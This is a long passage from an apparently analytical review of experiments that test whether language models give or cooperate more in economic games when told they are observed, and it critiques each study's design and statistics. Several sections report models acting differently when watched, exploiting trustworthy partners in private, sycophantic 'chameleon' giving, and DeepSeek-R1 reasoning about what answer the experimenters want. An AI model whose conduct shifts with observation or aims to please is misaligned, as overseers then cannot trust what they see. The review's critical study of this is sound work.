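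A recipient who meets the dictator can judge them or retaliate, so concern about image and strategic concern about reputation could each explain the increase. But the prospect of meeting also makes the recipient less of a stranger, which could raise giving even if the recipient never learned who the dictator was. Closeness had no significant effect in Cook and colleagues' currency game, where models offered a best friend about the same discount as an acquaintance.

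### Little room above half

Observation effects are hard to detect when a model already gives about 50% without an observer. Suppose it gives $50 out of $100 in 97% of runs and $40 in the rest, an average of $49.70. Even if adding a sentence about an observer turned every $40 gift into $50, the average would rise by only 30 cents. In a typical experiment with 30 runs per condition, the researcher would expect about one $40 gift without the observer and none with it, which would look like no effect.

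The observer sentence may still have changed the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities before it picks a token. Suppose the model is choosing between "50" and "30", and an observer sentence adds one point to the score of "50". If the two scores were equal before, the probability of "50" rises from 50% to 73%. If "50" was already five points ahead, it rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The score changes by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the answers barely change. With downloadable models, researchers can read the scores directly instead of counting answers.

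The rules allow a dictator to give more than half, and some models do. But a dictator who only wants to look fair has little reason to exceed an even split. GPT-4 gave $50 with or without a witness, which is consistent with either no concern for its image or a concern that an even split already satisfies. This ambiguity affects only tests for increased giving, because a model that gives half can still give less, for example if the prompt describes an observer who admires hard bargaining.

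Whether a model is at this ceiling can depend on the size of the pot. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, 300 times at each of several stakes. It gave exactly half every time when the pot was 20 or 200 rupees, and exactly 20% every time when the pot was 2,000. Telling the model it is being watched could therefore hardly raise giving at 200 rupees, but at 2,000 giving could rise by 30 percentage points before reaching half.

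### Offers that the other player can refuse

In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, the recipient (the responder) can refuse what the first player (the proposer) offers. The difference between a player's ultimatum offers and dictator gifts therefore estimates how much the player gives to avoid rejection. This difference also helps test the strategic reputation explanation, because a model that ignores a risk of rejection stated in the prompt is unlikely to work out what an onlooker might do later.

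Polachek and colleagues made this comparison with ten models and stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. They adapted their instructions from a 2011 experiment in rural India. They asked the model to respond as a human would, assured it of confidentiality and private payment, and pointed out that the smallest offer leaves the proposer with the most money. This is therefore a private baseline that encourages selfish offers, and there is no public version to compare it with.

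The table shows the average share that each model gave, with the five stakes weighted equally. Polachek and colleagues call two of the models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the identifiers in their appendix belong to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

| Model | Version from | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GPT-5.1" | 2025 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 22% | 37% |
| "Opus 4.1" | 2025 | 3% | 19% |
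| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 15% | 25% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 41% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 2025 | 35% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 49% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 7% | 2% |

Five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game, including four of the six from 2025. Polachek and colleagues suggest that the other five fail to distinguish a game in which the other player can retaliate from one in which they can't.

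The instructions may explain the lower ultimatum offers instead. The dictator prompt recommends the minimum offer in two short sentences, while the ultimatum prompt has a paragraph arguing that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. A model that follows this advice would offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood the threat of rejection. Kimi K1.5's drop from 35% to 5% seems more consistent with following the advice than with ignoring the rules.

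DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows that a model can detect such a push. In one ultimatum game, it wrote that the instructions favoured an offer of 1 rupee and that it might be that "the experiment is testing whether participants follow the rational advice given". It also discussed what answer the user wanted. This closely matches the definition of a demand effect, though written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect how a model reached its answer.

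Adding one sentence to the prompt also changed the offers substantially, even with no observer mentioned. The prompt already began by asking for a human response, but Polachek and colleagues repeated the request at the end of some ultimatum prompts. According to their regressions, this raised offers by about 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for "Opus 4.1" and 15 for GPT-4, and lowered them by 7 for Sonnet 4.5.

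In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models in the ultimatum game, with either a person or another AI as the responder. Among the three models from 2025, average offers to a person were 27 percentage points higher than offers to an AI for a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 and 7 points higher for GPT-5 mini, but 24 points lower for Gemma 3 27B. Of the three older models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B also offered people more, and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant difference.

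A model could be offering more to people strategically, because people often reject low offers and AI responders may be less demanding. When Araujo and Uhlig asked GPT-5 mini for the lowest share a responder should accept, its average answer was 0.2%. But a model might also treat people more kindly than machines. A dictator version with both kinds of recipient could separate these explanations, because recipients couldn't reject offers, but Araujo and Uhlig didn't run one.

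Some offers were far larger than caution would justify. Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, offered another AI about 92% of a $10 pot when playing for itself, but only about 20% when advising a person. The advisor prompt didn't state that the person wanted to earn as much as possible, unlike the one in the Federal Reserve paper. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that RLHF has made some models too accommodating. The models often explain their generosity as a way to make acceptance more likely, but a 92% offer leaves the proposer only about 8% even if it is accepted.

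### Trust games

There is much less baseline evidence for trust games. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies above includes one, so the main evidence is the 2023 experiment by Mei and colleagues with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, both long since replaced.

A dislike of inequality can't fully explain why GPT-4, as trustee, split the profit evenly after small investments. Suppose an investor with $100 sends $10, which is tripled to $30. The investor still has $90, so any repayment makes the two totals more unequal. A trustee who followed the Fehr–Schmidt formula would return nothing, whereas splitting the profit evenly means returning $20. GPT-4's repayments after small investments therefore look more like reciprocity, or a rule about sharing profits, than the even splits in dictator games do.

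An observation effect is also easy to misread, because a trustee can fairly split either the profit or the whole tripled sum. If mentioning an observer moved a model from splitting the profit to splitting the whole sum after a $50 investment, its average repayment would fall from $100 to $75, even though both splits follow a recognisable fairness rule. Researchers should therefore report how often each repayment occurs after each investment, not just the average.

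The investor's choice is harder to interpret. A model that sends $50 may expect a good repayment, but it may also send the money because every dollar triples. A dictator game in which the gift triples and the recipient can't return anything would help separate these reasons. If the model sends $30 there and $50 in the trust game, the extra $20 probably depends on the expected repayment. The ceiling is less of a problem in the trust game than in the dictator game, because an investor who already sends half could reasonably send more.

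## ChatGPT asked to explain its choice or told of a witness

Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT play the dictator game and the trust game. They tried asking the models to explain their choices in both games, but mentioned a witness only in the dictator game. The study appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in February 2024. It supports a much narrower claim than the press accounts that followed, which described ChatGPT as more generous when somebody is watching.

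### Models, players and prompts

Mei and colleagues used versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 from March 2023. Besides the dictator and trust games, the models played the ultimatum game, the public goods game, a five-round prisoner's dilemma and a game about risk. In the risk game, a player earns money for each box they open but loses everything if one contains a bomb.

The human data came from 88,595 people, mostly high-school and college students, who played on MobLab, a platform for classroom experiments, between 2015 and 2023. In the dictator game, they gave away about $26 of $100 on average.

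In the ordinary dictator prompt, Mei and colleagues told the model it was paired with another player and asked for "only one concrete choice", with the amount in square brackets. To ask for an explanation, they added "Please explain your choice." To introduce a witness, they added "The game host hands you $100." They describe the witnessed game as having "a non-paired player", so the wording about the other player may have changed too.

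The sentence about the host only implies an audience. When Mei and colleagues describe the trust game, they also mention a host, who multiplies the investment, but they don't call that host a witness.

### What changed in each game

GPT-3.5-Turbo's average gift in the dictator game rose from $35.20 to $41.70 when the prompt mentioned the host (p = 0.046). It rose to $46.20 when the prompt asked for an explanation (p = 0.002), and the most common gift moved from $30 to $50. GPT-4 gave $50 in all three versions of the prompt, which left little room for an increase.

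The table shows what the request for an explanation did in each game where Mei and colleagues report its effect.

| Role | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Average gift rose from $35.20 to $46.20 | Still gave $50 every time |
| Ultimatum proposer | Average offer fell from $45.20 to $42.90 (p = 0.54) | Offers varied slightly instead of always being $50 |
| Ultimatum responder | Not reported | Most common minimum demands stayed at $1 and $50 |
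| Trust game investor | No significant change (p = 0.44), but the largest investment rose from $60 to $100 | Invested slightly more |
| Trustee | Returned the investment plus half the profit more consistently | Returned the investment plus half the profit more often |

In their introduction, Mei and colleagues say that the chatbots become significantly more generous when asked to explain their choices or told that a third party will observe them. Their detailed results show this only for GPT-3.5-Turbo as dictator. In the trust game, asking GPT-3.5-Turbo for an explanation did not significantly change how much it invested, although it sent $36.30 on average and had plenty of room to invest more.

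The trustee results suggest that explaining a choice may make ChatGPT more likely to follow a recognisable rule, which isn't always the most generous option. Returning the investment plus half the profit, for example, means returning $100 after a $50 investment. Without being asked to explain, GPT-3.5-Turbo returned $112.50 on average, because it sometimes sent back the whole $150. If its answers moved closer to $100 when it had to explain them, its average repayment may have fallen, but Mei and colleagues don't report that average.

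The evidence for the witness effect is weak even in the dictator game. If all 30 sessions in each version produced a usable answer, a rough 95% confidence interval for the increase in the average gift is about −$1 to $14. For the explanation effect, the interval is about $3.50 to $18.50. The reported p-value for the witness effect, 0.046, comes from a test that compares ranks instead of averages, and it is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard correction for testing two prompt changes would lower the threshold to 0.025, and only the explanation effect would meet it.

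Mei and colleagues also tested several occupations. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave more as dictator when its system prompt made it a public relations specialist or a journalist, jobs that involve an audience. But it also gave more as an investment fund manager, so the increase was not specific to prompts that suggest being seen. Testing several occupations also makes an occasional p-value just below 0.05 less surprising, and Mei and colleagues call their own analysis of framing "far from systematic".

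Mei and colleagues don't report any human games with a witness added, although a PNAS media release included in Scimex's *Is ChatGPT a better person than you?* says that both humans and chatbots became more generous when told that a third party would observe them. Other experiments have found that people often give more when watched.

### Is explaining a choice like being watched?

Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better* treats the two prompt changes as one. It describes asking the bots to explain their moves as a way to simulate a third-party observer, and says the bots became more generous, as humans do.

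This makes some sense, because a person who must justify a choice usually expects somebody to hear the justification. The move from $30 to $50 also resembles behaviour in Andreoni and Bernheim's model, where having an audience leads people towards giving exactly half. The witness sentence instead made $30 and $40 GPT-3.5-Turbo's most common gifts. But with so few sessions, the $4.50 difference between the two prompts' average gifts could easily be due to chance.

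A request for an explanation can raise giving even when the prompt mentions no observer. It may make the model write more before it chooses. If the model has already written that an equal split would be fair, it is then more likely to write "50" than "30". If it writes the number first, the explanation can't affect that number, but the request for one still might, because it was already in the prompt.

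Mei and colleagues don't say whether the explanation or the choice came first, so their design can't rule out an effect of longer reasoning. The ordinary prompt didn't forbid explanations either. They list "fair" and "reasonable" among the notable words in answers from the free web version of ChatGPT, apparently from sessions that didn't ask for reasons. The comparison may be between some explanation and more explanation. By contrast, the dictator game prompt in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* allows only an integer as the answer, so the model can't write out reasons before choosing.

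Asking for an explanation may also favour choices that are easy to defend. An equal split is easy to justify as fair, whereas giving $30 takes more explaining. A model trained on human writing could associate a request for reasons with an even split, even if the prompt said that nobody would read the answer. The request would then be a norm cue, and the experiment can't distinguish this from image concern.

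The longer answers could also have caused errors in recording the choice, for example if a program mistook the amount kept for the amount given. Mei and colleagues checked the extracted numbers by hand, which largely rules this out. But they left out invalid answers, and they didn't replace them in the dictator, ultimatum and trust games. About 13% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers in these games were invalid. They don't report the rate for each prompt, so the request for an explanation could have changed which answers they counted.

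The witness prompt avoids most of these problems because it doesn't ask for reasons. This makes it the better test of the effect of being observed, although its wording is ambiguous and its result is weaker.

A better test of explanation would tell the model in advance that it must justify its choice, but have it state the amount it gives before writing anything else. Written reasoning then couldn't cause any increase in giving. A comparison prompt could ask the model to explain the rules instead of its choice. If giving rose only when the model had to justify its choice, something about justification would be the cause, but not necessarily the idea of an audience.

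### What "as if" means

Mei and colleagues are more careful about motives than the press coverage. They say that the chatbots act "as if" they are maximising an average of their own and their partner's payoffs, meaning that this formula fits the choices, whatever process produces them. The researchers also say that they have sidestepped the question of whether AI can think.

To find the formula, they suppose that a player puts weight b on their own payoff and 1 − b on their partner's. They then measure how far each choice k falls short of the best choice for that player:

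error(k) = (1 − U_b(k) / U_b*)².

U_b(k) is the expected value of the choice when the partner plays like a randomly drawn human, and U_b* is the value of the best available choice. The b with the lowest average error describes the player best. Across all the games, the best-fitting b was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people.

This formula cannot explain the framing results. With b = 0.5, keeping $65 and giving $35 is worth 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 35 = 50. Keeping everything or splitting the money evenly is also worth 50. Every dictator gift therefore has an error of zero, whether or not the prompt mentions a host.

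Mei and colleagues also use the square-root formula from earlier, which does distinguish between gifts. There, the best gift g satisfies

√(g / (100 − g)) = (1 − b) / b.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's average gift of $35.20 corresponds to a b of about 0.58. The value falls to 0.54 with the host and to 0.52 with the request for an explanation. The payoffs never change, so a fixed b can't produce these differences.

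One could fit a new b for each prompt, but each b would then describe only the model's answers to that prompt. Mei and colleagues want their estimates to predict behaviour in new settings, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices changed when they added a single sentence to the prompt.

They sometimes drop the "as if" and write that GPT-3.5-Turbo is more generous when it is "aware" of being witnessed. The experiment shows, at most, that the sentence about the host shifted the model's answers.

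### Henry's claim about observers

Henry (2024), in *Prompting Fairness*, claims to prove that AI "cares about the opinions of its observants". The evidence is 101 rounds of the dictator game with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Henry never compares rounds that mention an observer with rounds that don't.

Henry varied the model's role, its history and the identities of the players. In some rounds the model divided $100, and in others it received a random amount. Later prompts included the results of earlier rounds. In the final 40, the model played either a human resources executive or a rancher, and the recipient was either in need or a millionaire. The model could also choose whether to tell the recipient how much money it had started with. This comes closer to the question of what others can see, but because the model made that choice itself, the results can't be used to compare public and private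 giving.

In Henry's study, the executive gave the millionaire less than $50 in six of ten rounds, and the rancher did so in eight of ten. When asked afterwards, both denied that the recipient's wealth had affected the decision. From these explanations, Henry concludes that the model was trying to appear fair to the researcher as well as to the recipient.

The explanations were also doubtful when the recipient was poor. The executive gave $50 in all ten of those rounds, and each time the model said that the recipient's need had affected the amount, but it had also given $50 every time before Henry introduced the characters. Expressing sympathy for the poor and denying bias against the rich both sound good, so Henry's interpretation is possible. But a model that had learned to give acceptable reasons would say the same things to any reader. To test for a concern about the researcher's opinion,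 Henry would have needed to ask the same questions with and without a statement that a researcher would read the answers.

Before the characters appeared, Henry's model gave $50 every time it was the dictator, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave $35.20 on average in Mei and colleagues' ordinary game. Henry's prompts broke the task into steps to draw out the model's reasoning, so asking for reasons might have raised giving here too. But the two sets of prompts differ in too many other ways to be sure.

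### Newer models

No one seems to have published a replication of either the witness prompt or the explanation prompt on a model from 2025 or 2026. Wang and colleagues came closest, repeating four of the games, including the dictator game but not the trust game, on four models, among them GPT-4o and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. They changed the persona and the answer format but didn't add a witness or ask for explanations. GPT-4o gave $50 in all 100 of its ordinary dictator games.

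*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by the original team and new colleagues, used the ordinary prompts to compare models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. Most of the leading models of mid-2024 gave $50 as dictator. Of all the versions tested, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo made choices distributed most like people's. The model that responded to the witness and explanation prompts therefore came from a family whose choices were unusually varied, and many later models would probably give $50 with or without the added sentence.

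A useful replication would need a game in which the model normally gives less than half, such as the 2,000-rupee dictator game with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning models might also make the explanation prompt easier to interpret, because asking them to explain may add less reasoning than it did for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A rise in giving would then be more likely to come from expecting to justify the choice.

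## Public and private moves in cooperation games

Mei and colleagues added a sentence about a host but did not explicitly tell ChatGPT that anyone would see its choice. In SODE, Jung and colleagues told models either that their move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would go on a public record or that it would stay anonymous. Reasoning models cooperated more when told their move would be public.

### The SODE experiment

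Jung and colleagues tested five small models that anyone can download: three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) and two instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B).

In each trial, the model played one round with a stranger, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points described earlier. The prompt also showed some of the stranger's past moves and a public score between −5 and +5, which rose by one point for each past cooperation and fell by one for each defection.

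Half of the 1,000 main trials included a notice that the model's action would be recorded and visible to future opponents, with +1 to its reputation for cooperating and −1 for defecting. The other half included a notice that the action was anonymous and would not be recorded. The observability effect, which is the cooperation rate in public minus the rate in private, was +11.6 percentage points for the reasoning models and +3.9 points for the instruction-tuned models.

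The appendix breaks down several other results by model, but not this one. The average increase of 0.116 could mean that all three reasoning models changed by a similar amount, or that one rose by about 0.35 and the other two didn't change. Large differences between the models are plausible because they also differed widely in a separate repeated game, where Qwen3 cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous opponents than with exploitative ones, while Olmo cooperated only 2 points more.

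Jung and colleagues also don't give a confidence interval for the observability effect or make clear whether the 1,000 trials are per model or per group. If each group played 1,000 in total, a rough 95% interval is 0.05 to 0.18 for the reasoning models and −0.02 to 0.10 for the instruction-tuned ones. If each model played 1,000, the intervals are narrower, but the one for the instruction-tuned models still just includes zero. So the reasoning models as a group probably did respond to the notice, while the instruction-tuned models may not have. The intervals cover only sampling noise in these five models, so they are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

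### A reputation worth paying for

The observability effect can't separate image concern from strategic reputation, because the public notice mentions future opponents. The selfish reason to cooperate is strong. A model loses 1 or 2 points now by cooperating, depending on what the stranger does, but gains 3 or 4 points if just one later opponent cooperates instead of defecting because of the model's better score.

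A better score would probably persuade opponents to cooperate, at least if they were similar models. The reasoning models in SODE cooperated 53 percentage points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the instruction-tuned models 37 points more. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also finds that models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate more with partners who have a good reputation.

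The points in the notice suggest an even simpler explanation for the rise in cooperation. Jung and colleagues publish some of Qwen3's written reasoning from the repeated game. In one round, it supposed that the opponent would cooperate with probability p and calculated that cooperating was worth 3p points and defecting 4p + 1. Defecting always wins that comparison. Now suppose that a model reasons this way in a public trial but adds the reputation points to the game points:

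| Model's move | Stranger cooperates | Stranger defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Defect | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Cooperating is now never worse than defecting, and it is better if the stranger defects. A model could therefore cooperate more in public simply because it mixed up two kinds of points, without concern for its image or a plan for later games. The prompts asked the models to write down their reasoning, so anyone with the transcripts could check how often this happened, but none of the published examples come from the public and private trials.

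The notice also makes clear which choice earns approval, since cooperation gets a plus and defection a minus. This could act as a norm cue or produce a demand effect. Removing the opponent's score and history would not have solved this problem, and Jung and colleagues removed them in only ten control trials, all private.

### Reputation among newer models

Larger and newer models can also cooperate for selfish reasons when their moves are recorded. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a simplified trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. They told each model to maximise its own points. In one-shot games, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

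In the reputation version, models met a random partner each round and saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. The average payoff rose from 7% in one-shot games to 32%, on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. It reached only 23% when the models also saw how their partner's previous partners had behaved. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs or by what a rational player would do, and almost never by social norms.

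This shows that a model told to be selfish may still cooperate when others can see its record. It doesn't show how much of the increase in cooperation comes from being seen, because the models also saw their partners' records and played more than once. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, reputation tended to increase cooperation more when another round was less likely. A good reputation is less useful in that case, so this result counts against the idea that the models cooperated out of careful strategy.

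Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 134 effects from 117 papers on human behavior and found a small positive correlation between being observed and helping others (r = 0.141). The effect was stronger when participants expected their choice to influence how others in the experiment would treat them. This suggests that a strategic concern for reputation adds to the effect of being seen, although the studies compared also differ in other ways.

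Bradley and colleagues also found stronger effects in social dilemmas, such as public goods games, than in bargaining games, which by their definition include the dictator game. If models resemble people in this respect, SODE's 11.6 points may overstate how much a public notice would raise giving in a dictator game.

### Exploiting the most trustworthy stranger

Jung and colleagues also report that, in private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a score of +5 than against one with +4. The researchers suggest that the models tend to exploit highly trustworthy partners when their own reputation isn't at stake.

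This makes some sense. Defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the expected gain is largest against the most reliable cooperator. But it is almost as large against a stranger with +4, and a model that maximized only its own points would defect against everyone in private.

The dip could easily be noise. There are eleven possible scores, so each had about 91 trials, about 45 of them private. Jung and colleagues don't report a test of the difference between +4 and +5.

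If the scores are the sum of the moves shown, the two strangers' histories must also differ in length, because a score of +5 requires an odd number of moves and +4 requires an even number. For example, five cooperations give +5, while four cooperations, or five cooperations and a defection, give +4. The models may have responded to the length of the history instead of the score.

If the dip is real, it is evidence against the idea that these models simply reward good behaviour. It doesn't help separate image concern from strategic reputation, because telling a model that its moves are private removes the reason for both.

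### Contributions that others can overhear

In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied whether players' contributions to a public goods game were visible, without offering any future reward for a good reputation. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, played four characters with $20 each. The program multiplied the common pot by 1.6 and shared it equally, so each dollar contributed returned 40 cents to the giver.

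The characters lived in a simple text world with separate rooms, where they could hear only others in the same room. In five private games, each player went to a side room and told a moderator how much they would contribute. The five open games had no side room, and the players stated their contributions in front of everyone. Each game lasted one round.

The players contributed about 60% of their money (roughly $12) in the open games and 35% (roughly $7) in the private ones. Sreedhar and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.016). That p-value matches a test that treats the 40 contributions as independent, but players in an open game could hear and influence one another. With only five games of each kind, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

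The bigger problem is that the players took turns. Alice went first, followed by Bob, Casey and David. In the open games, David knew that the others would hear his contribution, but he had also heard theirs. If Alice, Bob and Casey each gave $12, David might give $12 to return their generosity or because $12 now seemed normal, even if he didn't care whether they heard him.

Alice hadn't heard any contributions, so a rise in her giving would be better evidence of an effect of being heard. But she too might have a strategic reason to give. An extra dollar costs her 60 cents after her share of the pot. She would break even if it led the other three to add a total of $1.50, since her share of that would be 60 cents. Sreedhar and colleagues report only overall averages for the two kinds of game, so Alice's choices can't be compared between them.

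The private games weren't completely private, because the moderator heard each contribution. The 25-point difference is therefore between telling only the moderator and telling the whole group. Sreedhar and colleagues wanted to simulate people, so the result may not show how GPT-4o mini would act when it isn't simulating a person.

They compare the 25-point difference with a 6-point difference in people and conclude that the simulation gets the direction right but exaggerates the size. The human figure comes from *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games* (Fiala and Suetens, 2017), which combined 71 studies of public goods games. In all of them, a fixed group played repeatedly and chose simultaneously. Average contributions were 41% when players learned what each group member had given and 39% when they didn't. The difference reached about 6 points only after Fiala and Suetens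 accounted for other features of the games, particularly how much each contributed dollar returned to the giver.

The human figure is therefore weak evidence of how much people would give in a one-shot game with spoken contributions, and it doesn't isolate the effect of being seen. Fiala and Suetens list several other ways in which seeing individual choices can increase cooperation. It can help players notice who has stopped contributing, let generous players signal their intentions, and encourage others to follow them. But contributions were about 12 points lower when players also learned what each group member had earned, perhaps because people copied the highest earner, who had contributed least.

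### Contributions listed one by one

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, ran a longer public goods game with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each of the 108 sessions had ten players and ten rounds. Each player started with 10 tokens and chose what share of their current wealth to contribute in each round. The program tripled the pot and divided it equally, so each contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to the giver.

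After every round, players in the public version saw what each player had contributed, while those in the anonymous version saw only the group average. Hu and colleagues also varied whether players knew when the game would end, and they replaced none, one or two of the players with "anchoring agents", simple programs that always contributed everything.

Without anchoring agents, contributions typically started at around 55% and then fell. Hu and colleagues estimate that they fell by 3.1 percentage points per round in the baseline condition. Public feedback fully offset this decline. Over the nine rounds after the first, the effect of feedback would add up to about 28 points.

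This estimate may depend on very few sessions. The regression allows the effect of public feedback to differ by model, number of anchoring agents and whether players know when the game ends. If the regression was coded in the usual way, the 3.1 points would apply only to DeepSeek V3 with no anchoring agents and one of the two ending conditions. Hu and colleagues ran three public and three anonymous sessions with that combination.

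Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to social pressure. But they describe the public version only as a change in feedback, so players apparently had to infer from seeing others' contributions that others could see theirs. The feedback alone may have changed their behavior. Suppose two anchoring agents contribute 100% and the other eight players contribute 50%. In the anonymous version, everyone sees an average of 60%. In the public version, they see two players giving everything and eight giving half, and might copy either set of players. Over several rounds, they can also learn who is reliable and reward or punish the group accordingly.

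### The "chameleon"

The same problem affects the study's most striking claim. Hu and colleagues asked every player to predict the others' average contribution, then subtracted this prediction from the player's own contribution. A player who predicted 60% and gave 65% would score +5 points. GPT-4.1 usually gave less than it predicted others would, but they report that it gave more when feedback was public and two anchoring agents were present. The interaction term in their regression is +3.8 points. They call this a "Chameleon Effect" and attribute it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to say or do what seems likely to win approval.

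Subtracting the prediction helps to rule out that GPT-4.1 gave more only because it predicted that the others would give more. But GPT-4.1 was unusually generous only when it was shown two individuals giving everything, so it may have copied them, whether or not it was trying to please anyone.

A final round provides some evidence against the sycophancy explanation. Each model played once with "9 new strangers". There were no anchoring agents and no record of earlier contributions, and the model kept only a summary of its own beliefs. GPT-4.1 mostly gave very little, but after playing with public feedback and two anchoring agents, it gave more than would be expected from the other conditions, by an estimated 2.14 tokens out of 10.

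Hu and colleagues take GPT-4.1's immediate return to self-interest when the scrutiny ended as confirmation that it had been feigning altruism. But in their own results, some of the extra generosity persisted after the scrutiny ended, which they describe elsewhere as a mask that stayed on. The summary of beliefs offers a simpler explanation. If it described people in this game as contributing a lot, GPT-4.1 could have used that as a guide with the new players.

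### One change to each experiment

The public notice in SODE could tell the model that someone who will never play the game will see its choice, without mentioning future opponents or a reputation score. A selfish model would then gain nothing by cooperating in public. If cooperation still rose, a strategic interest in reputation could not explain the increase, though the wording might suggest to the model that cooperation is expected.

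Sreedhar and colleagues could ask all four players to write down their contributions before anyone announced them. In the open games, the players would know in advance that the moderator would read out each name and amount. Players couldn't copy or reciprocate an earlier contribution, or influence a later one, since the game has only one round.

The game that Hu and colleagues used has ten rounds, so even players who choose simultaneously can react to what each of the others contributed earlier. The researchers could instead show every player only the group average and, in the public version, tell players that an audience outside the game sees each individual contribution. Players in both versions would then know equally little about one another. A difference between the versions in the first round, before any feedback, would be especially informative.

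## Monitoring, audience and evaluation varied outside money games

In the cooperation games, making a choice public usually changed something else too. Jung and colleagues also offered reputation points, and Sreedhar and colleagues let players hear what others had given. Three experiments outside money games vary observation more precisely. One changes the description of who is watching a debate, one changes a single sentence about a vote, and one keeps the prompt the same and alters the model itself. They measure word variety, votes about fruit and compliance with harmful requests rather than giving, so for research on economic games they are useful mainly for their methods.

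### Who is watching a debate

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether artificial intelligence is conscious. They ran 100 sessions of ten rounds each. All four copies in a session received the same system prompt, which included one of five versions of a notice about observation. Each version was used in 20 sessions.

| What the notice said | Average rise in word variety | Average message length (characters) |
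|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing, recording and evaluating you | 24.9% | 1,205 |
| The same, without mentioning a university | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI auditor is doing this, and no humans are | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Researchers are not observing you, and you are completely isolated | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience but are not observing you | 17.7% | 1,239 |

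Covas and Hidalgo Toledo measured word variety with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. They compared the last round of each debate with the first, so a change from 0.40 to 0.50 would count as a rise of 25%.

The five versions differed overall (p = 0.031), but only one pair differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Word variety rose 7.2 percentage points more with university monitoring than with the non-observing audience (p = 0.034), a difference of about one standard deviation (d = 1.05), which is large by convention.

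The more obvious comparison, between university monitoring and no monitoring, showed a difference of 4.3 points, or about 0.65 standard deviations, which was not significant. A rough 95% interval, before any correction, runs from about 0 to 8.6 points. The study's title therefore somewhat overstates the result on its main measure.

The result was clearer for message length. Debaters with an audience wrote longer messages than those in every other version (p < 0.001). Their messages were 34 characters, or about 3%, longer than those under university monitoring. That gap is nearly two standard deviations, but only because session averages hardly varied. The same can happen in dictator games. If a model almost always gives $50, a shift of one dollar can equal many standard deviations.

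Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also conclude that human evaluators have a stronger effect than an AI auditor, but the difference was 2.7 points and not significant. There is also some doubt about the AI auditor prompt, because their theory section describes it as another way of telling the debaters that they are in private. Its label in their data, "paraphrase_implicit", fits that description better than an auditor.

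In a reported second run of the other four versions, three of the four averages match the first run to one decimal place. This is closer than expected, because sessions varied enough that two independent averages of 20 sessions would typically differ by one or two points. The runs may therefore have shared some data.

Even a solid effect on word variety would be hard to attribute to image concern. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo found that monitored debaters made the same arguments as the others but organized them with numbered lists and headings. GPT-5.2 may simply have written more formally because the monitoring notice was formal. Longer texts also tend to repeat more words, so the ratio of distinct words to total words would rise if messages got shorter during a debate. The study reports only the average length over the whole session.

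Researchers could use the five versions in a dictator game, but apparently nobody has. Comparing a human observer with an automated one would be particularly useful, since a model could give more to please a person but not a machine. The notices would need editing, because they tell the debaters that the observers are evaluating their "ethical alignment", which in a dictator game comes close to asking for a generous gift.

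### Saying that nobody is watching

The unmonitored debaters were told that researchers at a university were "absolutely NOT" observing, monitoring, recording or evaluating them. This is an odd way to create privacy, because such an emphatic denial might suggest that someone is watching.

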